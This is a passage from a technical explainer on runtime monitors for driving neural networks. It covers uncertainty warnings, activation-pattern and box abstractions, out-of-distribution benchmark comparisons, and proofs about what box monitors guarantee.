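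This is a large improvement, and it didn't come from constant braking. But a run counts as safe if the car stops in front of the obstacle, so a safety of 0.90 does not mean that the car learned to steer around it. The car also still crashes in about one approach in ten. If approaches are independent, the probability of avoiding ten such obstacles in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

The result also depends on how the team chose the thresholds. They first ran the controller towards the obstacle without warnings and watched how the uncertainty changed, then set thresholds that would stop the car at a similar peak. Using the controller's own drives makes sense because its mistakes take the car to places that a recording of another driver might never include. But the same obstacle scenario then served as the test, and the study reports no test on a different hazard, so the 0.90 is evidence that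 the warning can detect the hazard it was tuned on.

The sample-size formula assumes that the controller and its thresholds are fixed before counting starts. Fresh simulations of the same scenario satisfy this assumption. If an engineer tried 100 combinations of thresholds on one set of runs and kept the best, the bound would have to hold for all 100 at once. Replacing γ by γ/100 raises the required number of runs from 738 to 1,659, and the result would still apply only to that scenario.

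Later studies separated tuning from testing more strictly. Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds using only the uncertainty on normal sunny laps, but they then reported each method at the strictness that had worked best on the failures. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a small failure predictor on 44 validation routes in CARLA and applied it unchanged to 240 new ones. Across three driving networks and two sets of routes, the predictor warned of 50 to 72 percent of failures and gave false alarms on 2.7 to 6.4 percent of the frames that no failure followed. At ten frames a second, even a 5 percent rate means one false alarm every two seconds if the alarms are evenly spread. These results are less impressive than a jump from 0.00 to 0.90, but they are better evidence of how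 a threshold performs in places where it wasn't tuned.

### The roundabout test

In the second test, the car started about 10 metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing the safety boundaries. Michelmore and colleagues varied the weather and measured how safely each controller drove without the warning system.

| Training method | Estimated safety (±0.05) |
|---|---|
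| Variational inference, all weather | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, all weather | 0.766 |
| Dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Dropout, with rain included | 0.58 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was less safe than variational inference, even though it makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the posterior. The gap is too large to be sampling error. Michelmore and colleagues attribute it to the high variance of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which caused more drives to leave the boundaries.

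Izmailov and colleagues blame random weights for errors on corrupted images, and these weights could also make a wide posterior harmful in new weather. On handwritten digits, one of their Bayesian networks fell to random guessing when they added fog or changed the brightness, while an ensemble stayed above 90 percent accuracy. Mean-field inference tends to underestimate variance, which may have kept the car steadier, but nobody has checked whether this happened on the roundabout. Another possible explanation is that the Hamiltonian samples represented the posterior poorly. The CARLA team took only 10 simulation steps per sample, compared with 70,248 in the large reference experiment on photographs, though the CARLA network had far fewer random weights.

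The dropout controller made no errors in the weather it was trained on. Its two scores suggest that it almost never completed the turn safely in the rain, since (0.87 + 0.87 + 0)/3 = 0.58 if the average gives equal weight to noon, afternoon and rain. With rain in only one drive out of twenty, the same controller would score about 0.83. A safety probability therefore applies to a controller in a particular mix of conditions, and the ±0.05 does not cover a change in that mix. The test also does not show whether low decision confidence would have stopped the car in the rain.

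### What the two bounds guarantee

The bound on η₁ guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimated safety is within θ of the controller's true safety in the simulator. It accounts for random variation in which drives were sampled, but not for differences between simulated and real rain or for situations that the engineers left out.

The bound on η₂ guarantees that the measured decision confidence is close to the share of the approximate posterior that lies near the chosen command. The bound also holds when the approximation is poor, because it relates the samples only to the distribution they were drawn from. Even with exact inference, decision confidence would measure whether the networks agree, not whether they are right. Suppose a recording fault had shifted every steering angle in the training data by 0.2 to the left. All the sampled networks would learn the shift, decision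 confidence would be close to 1, and the car would leave the road without a warning.

High decision confidence on every frame doesn't imply high probabilistic safety either. To find out whether the warnings prevent crashes, an engineer has to simulate the car with the warnings switched on and count the crashes, as Michelmore and colleagues did for the obstacle.

### Uncertainty and failure in 113,000 episodes

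The CARLA study tested a handful of scenarios. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined dropout uncertainty on a much larger scale in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. Their policy receives the road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. During training, 32 copies of the policy share each scene, and half earn a reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, which exposes the others to difficult situations.

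After training, the team ran 113,000 episodes, each following one simulated vehicle, on 10,000 maps from Waymo's driving data that were not used in training. They measured uncertainty with five dropout passes, using a score that adds the mutual information of the chosen action to the spread in the policy's estimates of how well the drive will go. When they sorted the episodes by this score, the rate of failures (collisions, departures from the road and unfinished drives) rose from 1.01 percent in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96 percent in the most uncertain tenth.

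They also used 1,000 training maps to fit a curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure. On the new maps, its expected calibration error was 0.014. This error is the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates across groups of episodes with similar predicted probabilities, weighted by group size. An average gap of 1.4 percentage points is small compared with 14.96 percent, but it is larger than the failure rate of the safest tenth. A predictor that gave every episode the overall failure rate would have a calibration error of about zero, but it would be useless as a monitor because it couldn't distinguish risky episodes from safe ones.

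The ranking is clearly informative, and the performance of a monitor that used it can be roughly estimated. The policy's separate failure rates add up to about 3.6 percent. A monitor that rejected the most uncertain tenth of episodes would therefore catch about 42 percent of the failures, or somewhat more if some episodes failed in several ways. It would miss the rest, and 85 percent of its rejections would be false alarms. The failure rate among accepted episodes would fall to about 2.3 percent. If the monitor accepted only the least uncertain tenth, one in a hundred of the accepted episodes would still fail.

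A ranking describes averages over the test episodes. A guarantee would need a limit on failures among accepted episodes and stated conditions under which it holds. Held-out data can supply such a limit under assumptions about how the episodes arise, as it does for distribution-free thresholds. Applying the sample-size formula here would be wrong, because about 11 vehicles share each map and a single collision can count as a failure for two of them.

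The calibration may also not hold in other locations. Marvi and colleagues tested the same policy on two other datasets, where it collided in nearly 10 percent of episodes instead of 2.25 percent, partly because the surrounding vehicles replayed recorded movements and didn't react. They report the calibration error only for the Waymo maps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists poor calibration under changed conditions as the limitation of uncertainty estimates in driving.

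A good overall ranking can also come from recognising situations that are difficult for every driver. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors that predict when a planned path's final heading will differ from a human driver's by more than 10 degrees. A monitor that knew only the navigation command, such as "turn left", gave a bad plan a higher warning score than a good one 79.5 percent of the time, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. A monitor that used the planner's internal values reached 91 percent. On sharp curves alone, where most of the errors occurred, every monitor was close to chance. Marvi and colleagues do not report the ranking separately for easy and difficult scenes, so their uncertainty score may likewise be better at distinguishing a busy junction from an empty road than at predicting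 which drives through the junction will end in a crash.

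## Monitors that compare neuron values with those seen in training

This kind of monitor needs only one pass through the network, while most uncertainty estimates need several networks or repeated passes through one. After training, an engineer runs the network on the training data once more and records the neuron values at the watched layer. In operation, the monitor rejects any input whose neuron values fall outside that record. The monitor doesn't change the network, so an engineer can add it to one that someone else trained.

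Deciding what counts as outside the record is hard. A layer with 40 neurons turns each image into a list of 40 numbers, called a vector, and a new image almost never produces exactly the same vector as a recorded one. A monitor that accepted only exact matches would reject nearly every image, so it must accept a larger set that contains all the recorded vectors and many others.

### An idea from program analysis

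Software engineers face a similar problem when they check a program without running it. Suppose a loop counter takes the values 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,998. An analysis tool can replace these thousand values with the interval from 0 to 1,998. The interval is enough to prove that the counter never runs past the end of a list with 2,000 entries. But it also contains odd numbers such as 7, so the tool can no longer prove that the counter is always even.

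Such a set, called an abstraction, contains every value it is meant to cover, usually along with others, and a computer can store and test it with little memory and computation. Patrick and Radhia Cousot described the interval version for programs in 1976, and *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) applied it to the vectors inside a neural network. A vector outside the abstraction differs from every recorded one, but an input unlike anything in the training data can also produce a vector inside it.

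### Patterns of active neurons

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an earlier monitor that uses an even simpler abstraction. It keeps one bit per neuron, which is 1 if the neuron's value is positive and 0 if the ReLU has set it to zero. For example, the vector (0, 2.3, 0.1) becomes the pattern 011. Neurons near the output tend to respond to high-level features, so the pattern roughly lists the features the network detected in the image.

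For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all training images that the network classifies correctly. If the network later labels a scooter as a car, the monitor rejects the label unless the scooter's pattern is among the stored car patterns.

A layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, about a trillion, so the monitor needs a compact way to store the ones that occurred. It uses a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that checks one neuron after another and ends in "stored" or "not stored". Patterns with parts in common share branches. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains.

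Exact matching is still too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of positions in which two patterns differ) of a stored pattern. If 001 is the only stored pattern, a tolerance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, one stored pattern and a tolerance of 2, the monitor accepts 821 patterns, including the stored one.

The table gives the results for a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19 percent of the validation images. The last column is calculated from the others.

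| Tolerance | Images rejected | Rejected images that were errors | Errors that the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A larger tolerance makes each rejection more likely to be justified, but at a tolerance of 2 the monitor misses 84 percent of the errors. Increasing the tolerance worked much better for a monitor that checked stop signs in a traffic-sign classifier. Raising it from 0 to 3 cut rejections from 33 percent of images to 4.6 percent, and the monitor still caught three quarters of the errors it had caught before. An engineer therefore has to choose the tolerance separately for each network, using labelled images.

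Decision diagrams become impractical beyond roughly 200 neurons, and many layers have more. For the traffic signs, the 2018 team monitored only 21 of 84 neurons, those whose values most affected the score for "stop". In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a later alternative that stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor. Its developers also applied it to convolutional layers, and it outperformed other detectors of the time.

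A monitor with one bit per neuron discards the size of each neuron's value. Values of 0.01 and 50 both become 1, so the bit pattern may not change even if glare makes a neuron respond far more strongly than it did in training.

### The box monitor

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling keep the sizes. Their monitor stores a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, which together form a box. An engineer builds it as follows:

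1. Run the network on the training data and collect the vectors at the watched layer, leaving out images that the network misclassifies.
2. Separate the vectors by class, and divide each class into clusters of nearby vectors.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

In operation, the monitor accepts the network's predicted class if the new vector lies inside at least one of that class's boxes, meaning that every neuron value is between that box's stored limits. Otherwise it rejects the prediction.

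For the second step, Henzinger and colleagues use k-means clustering, which places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. The program increases k until another cluster would improve the fit by less than a chosen fraction τ. A smaller τ gives more and tighter boxes.

Storing a box for d neurons takes 2d numbers, regardless of how many training images were used to build it, and checking a vector against it takes at most 2d comparisons. The method also works with any activation function, whereas on-off patterns rely on ReLU.

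In their example, the watched layer has two neurons. Five training inputs of one class produce the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39, so the box is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39].

Suppose the network assigns a new input with vector (0.03, 0.35) to this class. Both values are within their limits, so the monitor accepts the prediction, although no training input produced that vector. If the vector is instead (0.10, 0.30), the first value is above its limit of 0.04, so the monitor rejects the prediction.

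The monitor checks a vector only against the box for the class the network predicted. The other class in the example has the box [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The vector (0.40, 0.48) lies inside that box, but the monitor rejects it if the network predicted the first class.

### Combinations that never occurred

A box limits each neuron separately, so it cannot represent which values occur together. If the recorded vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box is [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also contains (0, 1), where one neuron is active without the other. If one neuron responds to wheels and the other to a car body, the monitor would accept wheels without a body even though every training image showed both or neither.

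The on-off monitor does better here. It stores 00 and 11, so it rejects 01 with a tolerance of 0. With a tolerance of 1, it accepts 01 and loses this advantage.

Clustering helps the box monitor by placing (0, 0) and (1, 1) in separate boxes. But if each cluster contained only one vector, the monitor would again accept only exact matches. In practice, clusters contain many vectors, and each box still allows some combinations that never occurred in training.

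Distance-based detectors can take correlations into account directly. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the mean, relative to the usual spread in that direction. For two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the squared distance is

(x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19.

The vector (2, 2) is at a distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) is at 8.9. A box from −3 to 3 would accept both. However, a mean and a correlation describe only a single oval cloud, and real neuron values may form several clouds or curved ones.

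Another remedy is a more detailed abstraction, such as an octagon, which also limits the sum and difference of every pair of neuron values. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a difference of 0, so their octagon excludes (0, 1). For 40 neurons, however, this adds 3,120 limits to the box's 80.

Henzinger and colleagues compared octagons in one layer of a digit classifier with boxes in four layers. The boxes detected more novelties with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This suggests that monitoring more layers is a better use of computation than fitting a more complex shape in one. It does not mean that correlations between neurons are unimportant, because the boxes had information from three more layers.

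### Experiments with held-out classes

Henzinger and colleagues created novel inputs by training classifiers on only some of the classes in a dataset and testing them on every class. For instance, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 has no correct label for a 7, so the monitor should reject any label the network predicts for it. They repeated this with different numbers of known classes on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs.

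Softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because it often gave novelties a confidence close to 1. Boxes detected such novelties better. Monitoring several layers helped most in these cases. When the network had been trained on many digits, monitoring only the last hidden layer worked nearly as well. Combining boxes with a softmax threshold gave no clear improvement.

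The monitor took between 0.2 and 0.7 milliseconds per image on a laptop. It checked 10,000 images of digits in 2 seconds, while the on-off monitor took 17 seconds and also ran out of memory on a layer with 84 neurons. Building the boxes took 8 seconds and building the patterns took 48, but the time for the boxes excludes clustering, which took almost 160 seconds on average. Clustering happens before deployment, so it does not slow the monitor down in the car.

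False alarms came mainly from too little data. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, and the boxes were still growing when the last images were added. The team therefore used coarser clusters and made the boxes 10 percent larger.

In a separate test, they added the test images of the known classes to the record. This removed the false alarms, because the monitor always accepts vectors it has recorded, and it often barely reduced the detection of novelties. A larger training set might therefore reduce false alarms with little loss of detection.

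### Enlarging the boxes

An engineer can also reduce false alarms without more data by enlarging every box around its centre. The example box is centred at (0.02, 0.33) and extends 0.02 and 0.06 to either side. Enlarging it by 10 percent gives [−0.002, 0.042] × [0.264, 0.396], so the monitor now accepts (0.041, 0.33), which it would have rejected before. It also accepts any novel input whose neuron values fall in the added margin.

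For a classifier trained on five of the ten digits, an enlargement of 9 percent removed all false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues found this value by examining results for a range of sizes, so new images could still cause false alarms.

Enlarging each interval by a percentage of its width has no effect on a neuron that was zero in every recorded vector, because the neuron's interval has zero width. The monitor then rejects any input that activates the neuron even slightly. The 2023 tutorial gives a version that avoids this by extending every interval by a small constant δ at both ends.

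### Choosing the clusters and recording errors

Henzinger and colleagues give little guidance on how finely to cluster the vectors. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, address this by measuring how much empty space clustering removes. They divide the single box around all n vectors into a grid, with n intervals per neuron, and count the cells that the smaller boxes around the clusters touch.

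In the example, five vectors give a grid of 5 × 5 cells. After clustering, one box touches four cells and the other touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 0.28, and the monitor no longer accepts most of the original box. Coverage changes little at very large or very small values of τ, so an engineer can focus on the values in between.

Wu and colleagues also store boxes for images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts a vector that lies only in boxes for correctly classified images, reports "uncertain" if the vector lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects any other vector.

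Another of their examples shows why this is useful. The correct predictions for a class form two clusters, with boxes [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71]. The recorded errors lie between them, in [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]. One large box around both clusters would contain all the errors, so the original monitor would accept them, while a monitor with separate boxes rejects them.

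A monitor may give many uncertain verdicts because its boxes are too large, or because the network produces similar vectors for right and wrong predictions, which no choice of boxes will fix. Having few uncertain verdicts does not prove that a monitor is good, because boxes that each contain a single vector will hardly ever overlap.

Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for one digit classifier, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Most monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures, and smaller clusters reduced the misses. The best τ differed between classes. Monitoring the output layer worked best for the digit classifier, but the fourth-last layer was usually better for a clothing classifier, and they found no rule for predicting which layer would work best.

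### False alarms from small changes in the input

Monitors worked less well on a physical vehicle than on standard image datasets. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that monitors on a laboratory race track raised too many false alarms, partly because the lighting changed slightly during the day. Enlarging the abstraction with validation data did not solve the problem.

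Cheng instead calculates how far small input changes could move each neuron value, and enlarges the record by that amount. The neuron from the first section, with weights 0.5 and −1 and incoming values of 4 and 1, has a value of 1. If each incoming value can change by up to 0.2, the neuron's value can be as low as 0.5 × 3.8 − 1.2 = 0.7 or as high as 0.5 × 4.2 − 0.8 = 1.3. The monitor records the interval from 0.7 to 1.3 instead of the single value 1.

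The program repeats this calculation layer by layer until it reaches the watched layer. The monitor then accepts every input whose pixels each differ from those of a training input by at most the chosen amount. An engineer can instead apply the allowance to the values in a later layer.

On the race track, a network computed points for the vehicle to steer towards. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62 percent of images, and the new construction reduced this to 0.125 percent. At ten images a second, false alarms would occur every 80 seconds instead of every 16, if they were evenly spread. The new monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

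Some other monitors in the trial raised no false alarms but rarely gave a warning. The interval calculation can contribute to this because it does not track how neuron values depend on each other. For example, if a later neuron subtracts a value from an exact copy of itself, the result is always 0. But if the calculation uses only the range of each value, 0.7 to 1.3, it gives a result between −0.6 and 0.6. Over many layers, these overestimates can make the boxes too large to be useful.

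The same paper combines the two kinds of abstraction. Three cutoffs divide each neuron's range into four intervals, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the monitor stores the combinations of intervals that occurred in training. This preserves some information about both the size of the values and which ones occur together, but it requires a larger decision diagram. The 2023 tutorial warns that Hamming distance is no longer a sensible tolerance with this encoding. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 01 and 11, which are further apart, differ in only one.

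### Outliers and new classes

A single unusual training image can permanently widen a box, because the box's bounds are the lowest and highest values seen in training. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a remedy that Hashemi and colleagues proposed in 2021. For each neuron, their monitor stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and uses the interval from μ − κσ to μ + κσ. It rejects an input only if more than a permitted number of neurons have values outside their intervals.

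The number of values allowed outside their intervals matters when the monitor watches many neurons. If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, 0.27 percent of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. With 100 independent neurons and intervals set at three standard deviations, about 24 percent of ordinary inputs would have at least one value outside its interval, but only about 0.3 percent would have more than two. Real neuron values are neither independent nor exactly bell-shaped, so an engineer has to check these rates on data. The Gaussian monitor may also reject some of its own training inputs, which a box monitor never does.

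Other false alarms arise from things that were missing from the training set. Wu and colleagues describe a system by Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger in which a person labels inputs from unknown classes, and the system then retrains the network and adapts the monitor. Boxes suit this because adding a vector only requires comparing it with the stored limits. A wrong label could do lasting damage, though, because a box that grows to include a mislabeled vector does not shrink again by itself.

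Object detectors present a further difficulty because they may report several objects in one image, some correctly and others incorrectly. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues expected on-off patterns to work for YOLO, a detector that divides the image into a grid and proposes objects for each cell. Hashemi and colleagues published a monitor for object detectors in 2023.

### Rules from a decision tree

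Boxes limit every neuron in the watched layer, although only a few may matter for a given class. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that selects the relevant neurons with a decision tree. The tree splits the training vectors repeatedly, each time by whether one neuron's value exceeds a cutoff. If a path through the tree leads only to images that the network correctly labelled as a 5, the conditions along that path become a rule for recognising a correct 5. The rule is also a box, but it leaves most neurons unlimited.

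For a digit classifier, a rule with 12 conditions covered 4,332 training images of the digit 5. On separate test images, it covered 78 percent of the correctly classified fives and no other images. A solver took 15 seconds to prove that the network outputs 5 throughout a region around the training images that satisfy the rule. For a rule about the digit 2, the solver excluded six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on the remaining three.

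Prophecy can also learn rules for wrong predictions, and in operation it marks each prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Gopinath and colleagues found that running the decision tree directly took about 70 percent less time on average than searching a list of rules.

The method did much worse on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. The team collected 263,168 neuron values for each of 497 pictures of cars and trucks, and used only some of the pictures to find rules. The rules made no mistakes on those pictures, but on the others, the main rule for correct answers was right only 67 percent of the time. The main rule for wrong answers was right 36 percent of the time and found only 8 percent of the errors. With over 500 times as many neuron values as pictures, a decision tree can easily find splits that work only by chance.

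### From accept or reject to a graded score

The original box monitor gives the same output for a vector barely outside a box as for one far away. This also makes it hard to compare with detectors that produce a score, because it has no threshold that an engineer can adjust until both raise the same number of false alarms. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of the monitor that produce a score.

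The first version counts the values that lie outside the nearest box of the predicted class, meaning the box with the lowest count. The second adds up how far outside they are. With the example box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39], the vectors (0.041, 0.33) and (0.10, 0.30) both have a count of 1, but their distances are 0.001 and 0.06.

If the network is unsure about the class, the monitor may check the wrong boxes by using those of the top choice. Another variant therefore averages the scores for all classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. For example, if two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and counts of 10 and 50, the weighted count is 26.

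The method also extends boxes to convolutional layers. Storing limits for every position in the image would make the monitor sensitive to small shifts, so Yahiaoui and colleagues summarise each feature map by its lowest value, its highest value and the share of positions where it is active. Moving a pedestrian a few pixels to the left barely changes these numbers. The method forms clusters using only the shares of active positions, because clustering works poorly with very long vectors. It then builds the boxes from all the summaries and the last hidden layer.

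The monitor still takes little time to build and run. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, building it took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network. On the whole test set, the network took 4 seconds and the monitor's scoring added 0.8 seconds.

### Boxes and distance-based detectors

A graded score let Yahiaoui and colleagues test boxes on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. Far novelties, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, differ strongly from the training images. Near novelties are photographs similar to the training images but of classes that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of random pairs in which each score ranked the unfamiliar image above the familiar one. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and larger photographs than the two CIFAR sets.

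| Score | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 93.0 | 82.4 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Box count, predicted class | 94.5 | 88.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 77.5 | 75.5 |
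| Box count, weighted by class | 94.5 | 88.7 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| SCALE | 86.4 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

For far novelties, the weighted box count beat both distance-based detectors on all three datasets. For near novelties, the differences were small on the CIFAR datasets, and on CIFAR-100 softmax confidence did about as well as the boxes. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal values before the network computes an output, was the best method on ImageNet-1K but did worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. Boxes therefore now match distance-based detectors and often beat them, but they are not the best choice everywhere.

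Results on two transformers were similar. The weighted count scored highest for near novelties, with 82.3 and 83.0, against 80.1 and 78.3 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. For far novelties, it scored slightly below the best alternative on both networks.

On CIFAR-100, watching up to four convolutional layers as well as the last hidden layer raised the score for far novelties from 83.5 to 89.9 but lowered it for near ones from 79.6 to 76.2. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which distinguish a house number from a photograph of a dog but not one animal from another.

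A monitor with a high ranking score can still reject many images unnecessarily. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that catches 95 percent of far novelties, the weighted count rejects 20 percent of familiar images. On ImageNet-1K, with a threshold that catches 95 percent of near novelties, it rejects 66 percent. The benchmark counts an image as familiar even if the network misclassifies it, so these figures don't measure how many of the network's errors a monitor catches. Other studies have tested this directly, for example on runway images.

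Boxes need less memory than nearest-neighbour detectors, which store the training vectors. For a layer with 512 neurons and 50,000 training images, a nearest-neighbour detector stores 25.6 million numbers, while boxes for ten classes with 70 clusters each need about 717,000. The basic Mahalanobis method needs about 267,000, for the class means and one shared covariance matrix, but it assumes that the neuron values of every class spread out in the same oval shape.

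### Comparing monitors with Monitizer

The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for choosing a monitor, which includes 19 monitors, 9 datasets and 15 trained networks. An engineer can use it, for instance, to find the settings that detect the most blurred images while accepting at least 70 percent of familiar ones. The tool then reports results separately for noise, rotation, changed contrast, new objects and other kinds of novelty.

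On a digit classifier, GradNorm ranked noisy images above familiar ones in 89 percent of pairs, the best result for noise, but scored 0 for images with inverted colours. A Mahalanobis detector scored 62 for noise and 100 for inverted colours. Hashemi and colleagues' Gaussian monitor scored 48 for noise, 0 for inverted colours and 16 for Japanese characters. A score of 0 means that the monitor ranked every pair the wrong way round, so it still separates the two groups of images perfectly. Reversing the Gaussian monitor's ranking would give 52, 100 and 84, so its low scores may come from a reversed sign rather than a poor monitor.

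The original box monitor is missing from this comparison because it has no single threshold to vary. In another test, Azeem and colleagues included it among four monitors that they tuned to detect photographs while accepting at least 70 percent of the digits. The Gaussian monitor detected the most photographs but accepted only about 70 percent of the digits, less than the other three. A fair comparison of detection rates would require all four to reject the same share of digits.

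## What can be proved when a monitor accepts an input

Unlike benchmark results, a proof about a monitor can cover untested inputs, provided they meet the proof's assumptions. The simplest proofs about box monitors concern rejected inputs, but engineers can also prove some facts about accepted ones.

### Two propositions about rejections

Henzinger and colleagues prove two propositions about their box monitor. The first is that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it, because the boxes contain every recorded vector. This is useful for checking the software, but a car's camera will hardly ever record a training image again.

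The second proposition applies once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then raises no false alarms, because it rejects a prediction only when the input does not belong to the predicted class.

This follows from the definition. If no correctly classified input can enlarge the boxes, all such inputs already lie inside them. An unbounded box has also converged, since nothing can enlarge it, but it accepts every input. The proposition therefore does not guarantee that the monitor avoids misses.

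Nobody can confirm convergence from finite data. In the earlier example, the first neuron's interval ends at 0.04, and the next image might produce 0.041. Suppose an engineer tries 10,000 new, independent images and none falls outside the boxes. If a share p of all images fell outside, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is 0.0003. The engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that p is at most about 0.03 percent. At ten images a second, there could still be a false alarm every five and a half minutes on average. The limit on p also holds only while conditions stay the same.

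Neither proposition guarantees that an accepted prediction is right, so Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a different kind of novelty detector in parallel.

### Proving a limit on the network's output

A safety engineer might want to prove that a steering network never turns far left when the road bends right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, describe two obstacles. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixel values, and networks with millions of neurons are hard for any verification tool to handle. Trying to prove the property for every possible image also fails, because the solver finds textureless counterexamples that no camera would record on a road.

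Their solution is to cut the network at the watched layer. They build a box from the training data, as for a box monitor, and analyse only the layers between the box and the output. If R is the set of unsafe outputs, the solver searches for a vector v that satisfies

mᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ Mᵢ for every neuron i, and g(v) ∈ R,

where mᵢ and Mᵢ are the limits of the box and g stands for the remaining layers. With ReLU neurons, the solver can treat each neuron as a choice between two linear cases, so it can settle the question exactly if it has enough time.

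If the later layers map no vector in the box to an output in R, every image whose neuron values lie in the box produces an output outside R. During operation, the monitor checks whether each image's neuron values lie in the box. The proof does not depend on the earlier layers or on what the image shows, so it also covers unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts.

In the example box, v₁ lies in [0, 0.04] and v₂ in [0.27, 0.39]. Suppose the last layer computes the steering command 3v₁ − v₂, and negative commands turn the car left. For any input the monitor accepts, the command is at least 3 × 0 − 0.39 = −0.39 and at most 3 × 0.04 − 0.27 = −0.15, so it turns the car left.

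Acceptance limits the command but does not show that turning left is correct, because very different inputs can produce vectors in the same box. If an image of a right-hand bend produced the vector (0.03, 0.35), the monitor would accept the command −0.26, and the car would leave the road on the left.

The same calculation shows how far an engineer can enlarge the box to reduce false alarms. If v₂ stays at or above 0.27, the upper limit for v₁ can rise from 0.04 to 0.09 before a right turn becomes possible. Above 0.09, the box contains vectors that lead to a right turn, so the proof fails even if no real image produces them.

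### A network for a German motorway

A single box around a whole training set contains vectors from both left and right bends, so the solver needs a way to distinguish them. Cheng and colleagues train a small extra network to recognise right-hand bends from the same neuron values. The solver then searches the box for a vector that the extra network classifies as a right-hand bend but that makes the steering network turn far left.

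They applied this to a network from Audi that computes the next point and direction for a car to follow, using data from one section of the A9 motorway. They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect that the network is the main reason. The failed proof alone cannot confirm this, because a vector in the box need not correspond to any real image.

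Plain boxes were often too coarse for a proof, so the team sometimes also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the small example, v₂ − v₁ was never below 0.26 in the five training vectors. If v₁ is 0.04, v₂ must be at least 0.30, and the largest command falls from −0.15 to −0.18. One of the training vectors produces exactly this command, so no further constraint based on those vectors could lower the limit. Checking the difference takes the monitor only one more subtraction and two more comparisons.

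The extra network introduces an assumption that the box monitor does not check. If 2 percent of all images show a right-hand bend that the extra network fails to recognise, the proof does not cover them, so the guarantee holds with a probability of only 98 percent. For some conditions, the extra network does little better than chance, as Cheng and colleagues found when they trained one to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes, probably because the layers near the output had discarded that information.

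### Boxes of weights

A Bayesian network has a distribution over its weights, so a proof about one setting of the weights is not enough. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, choose a region T of inputs and a set S of safe outputs, and define

P_safe = P(fʷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T),

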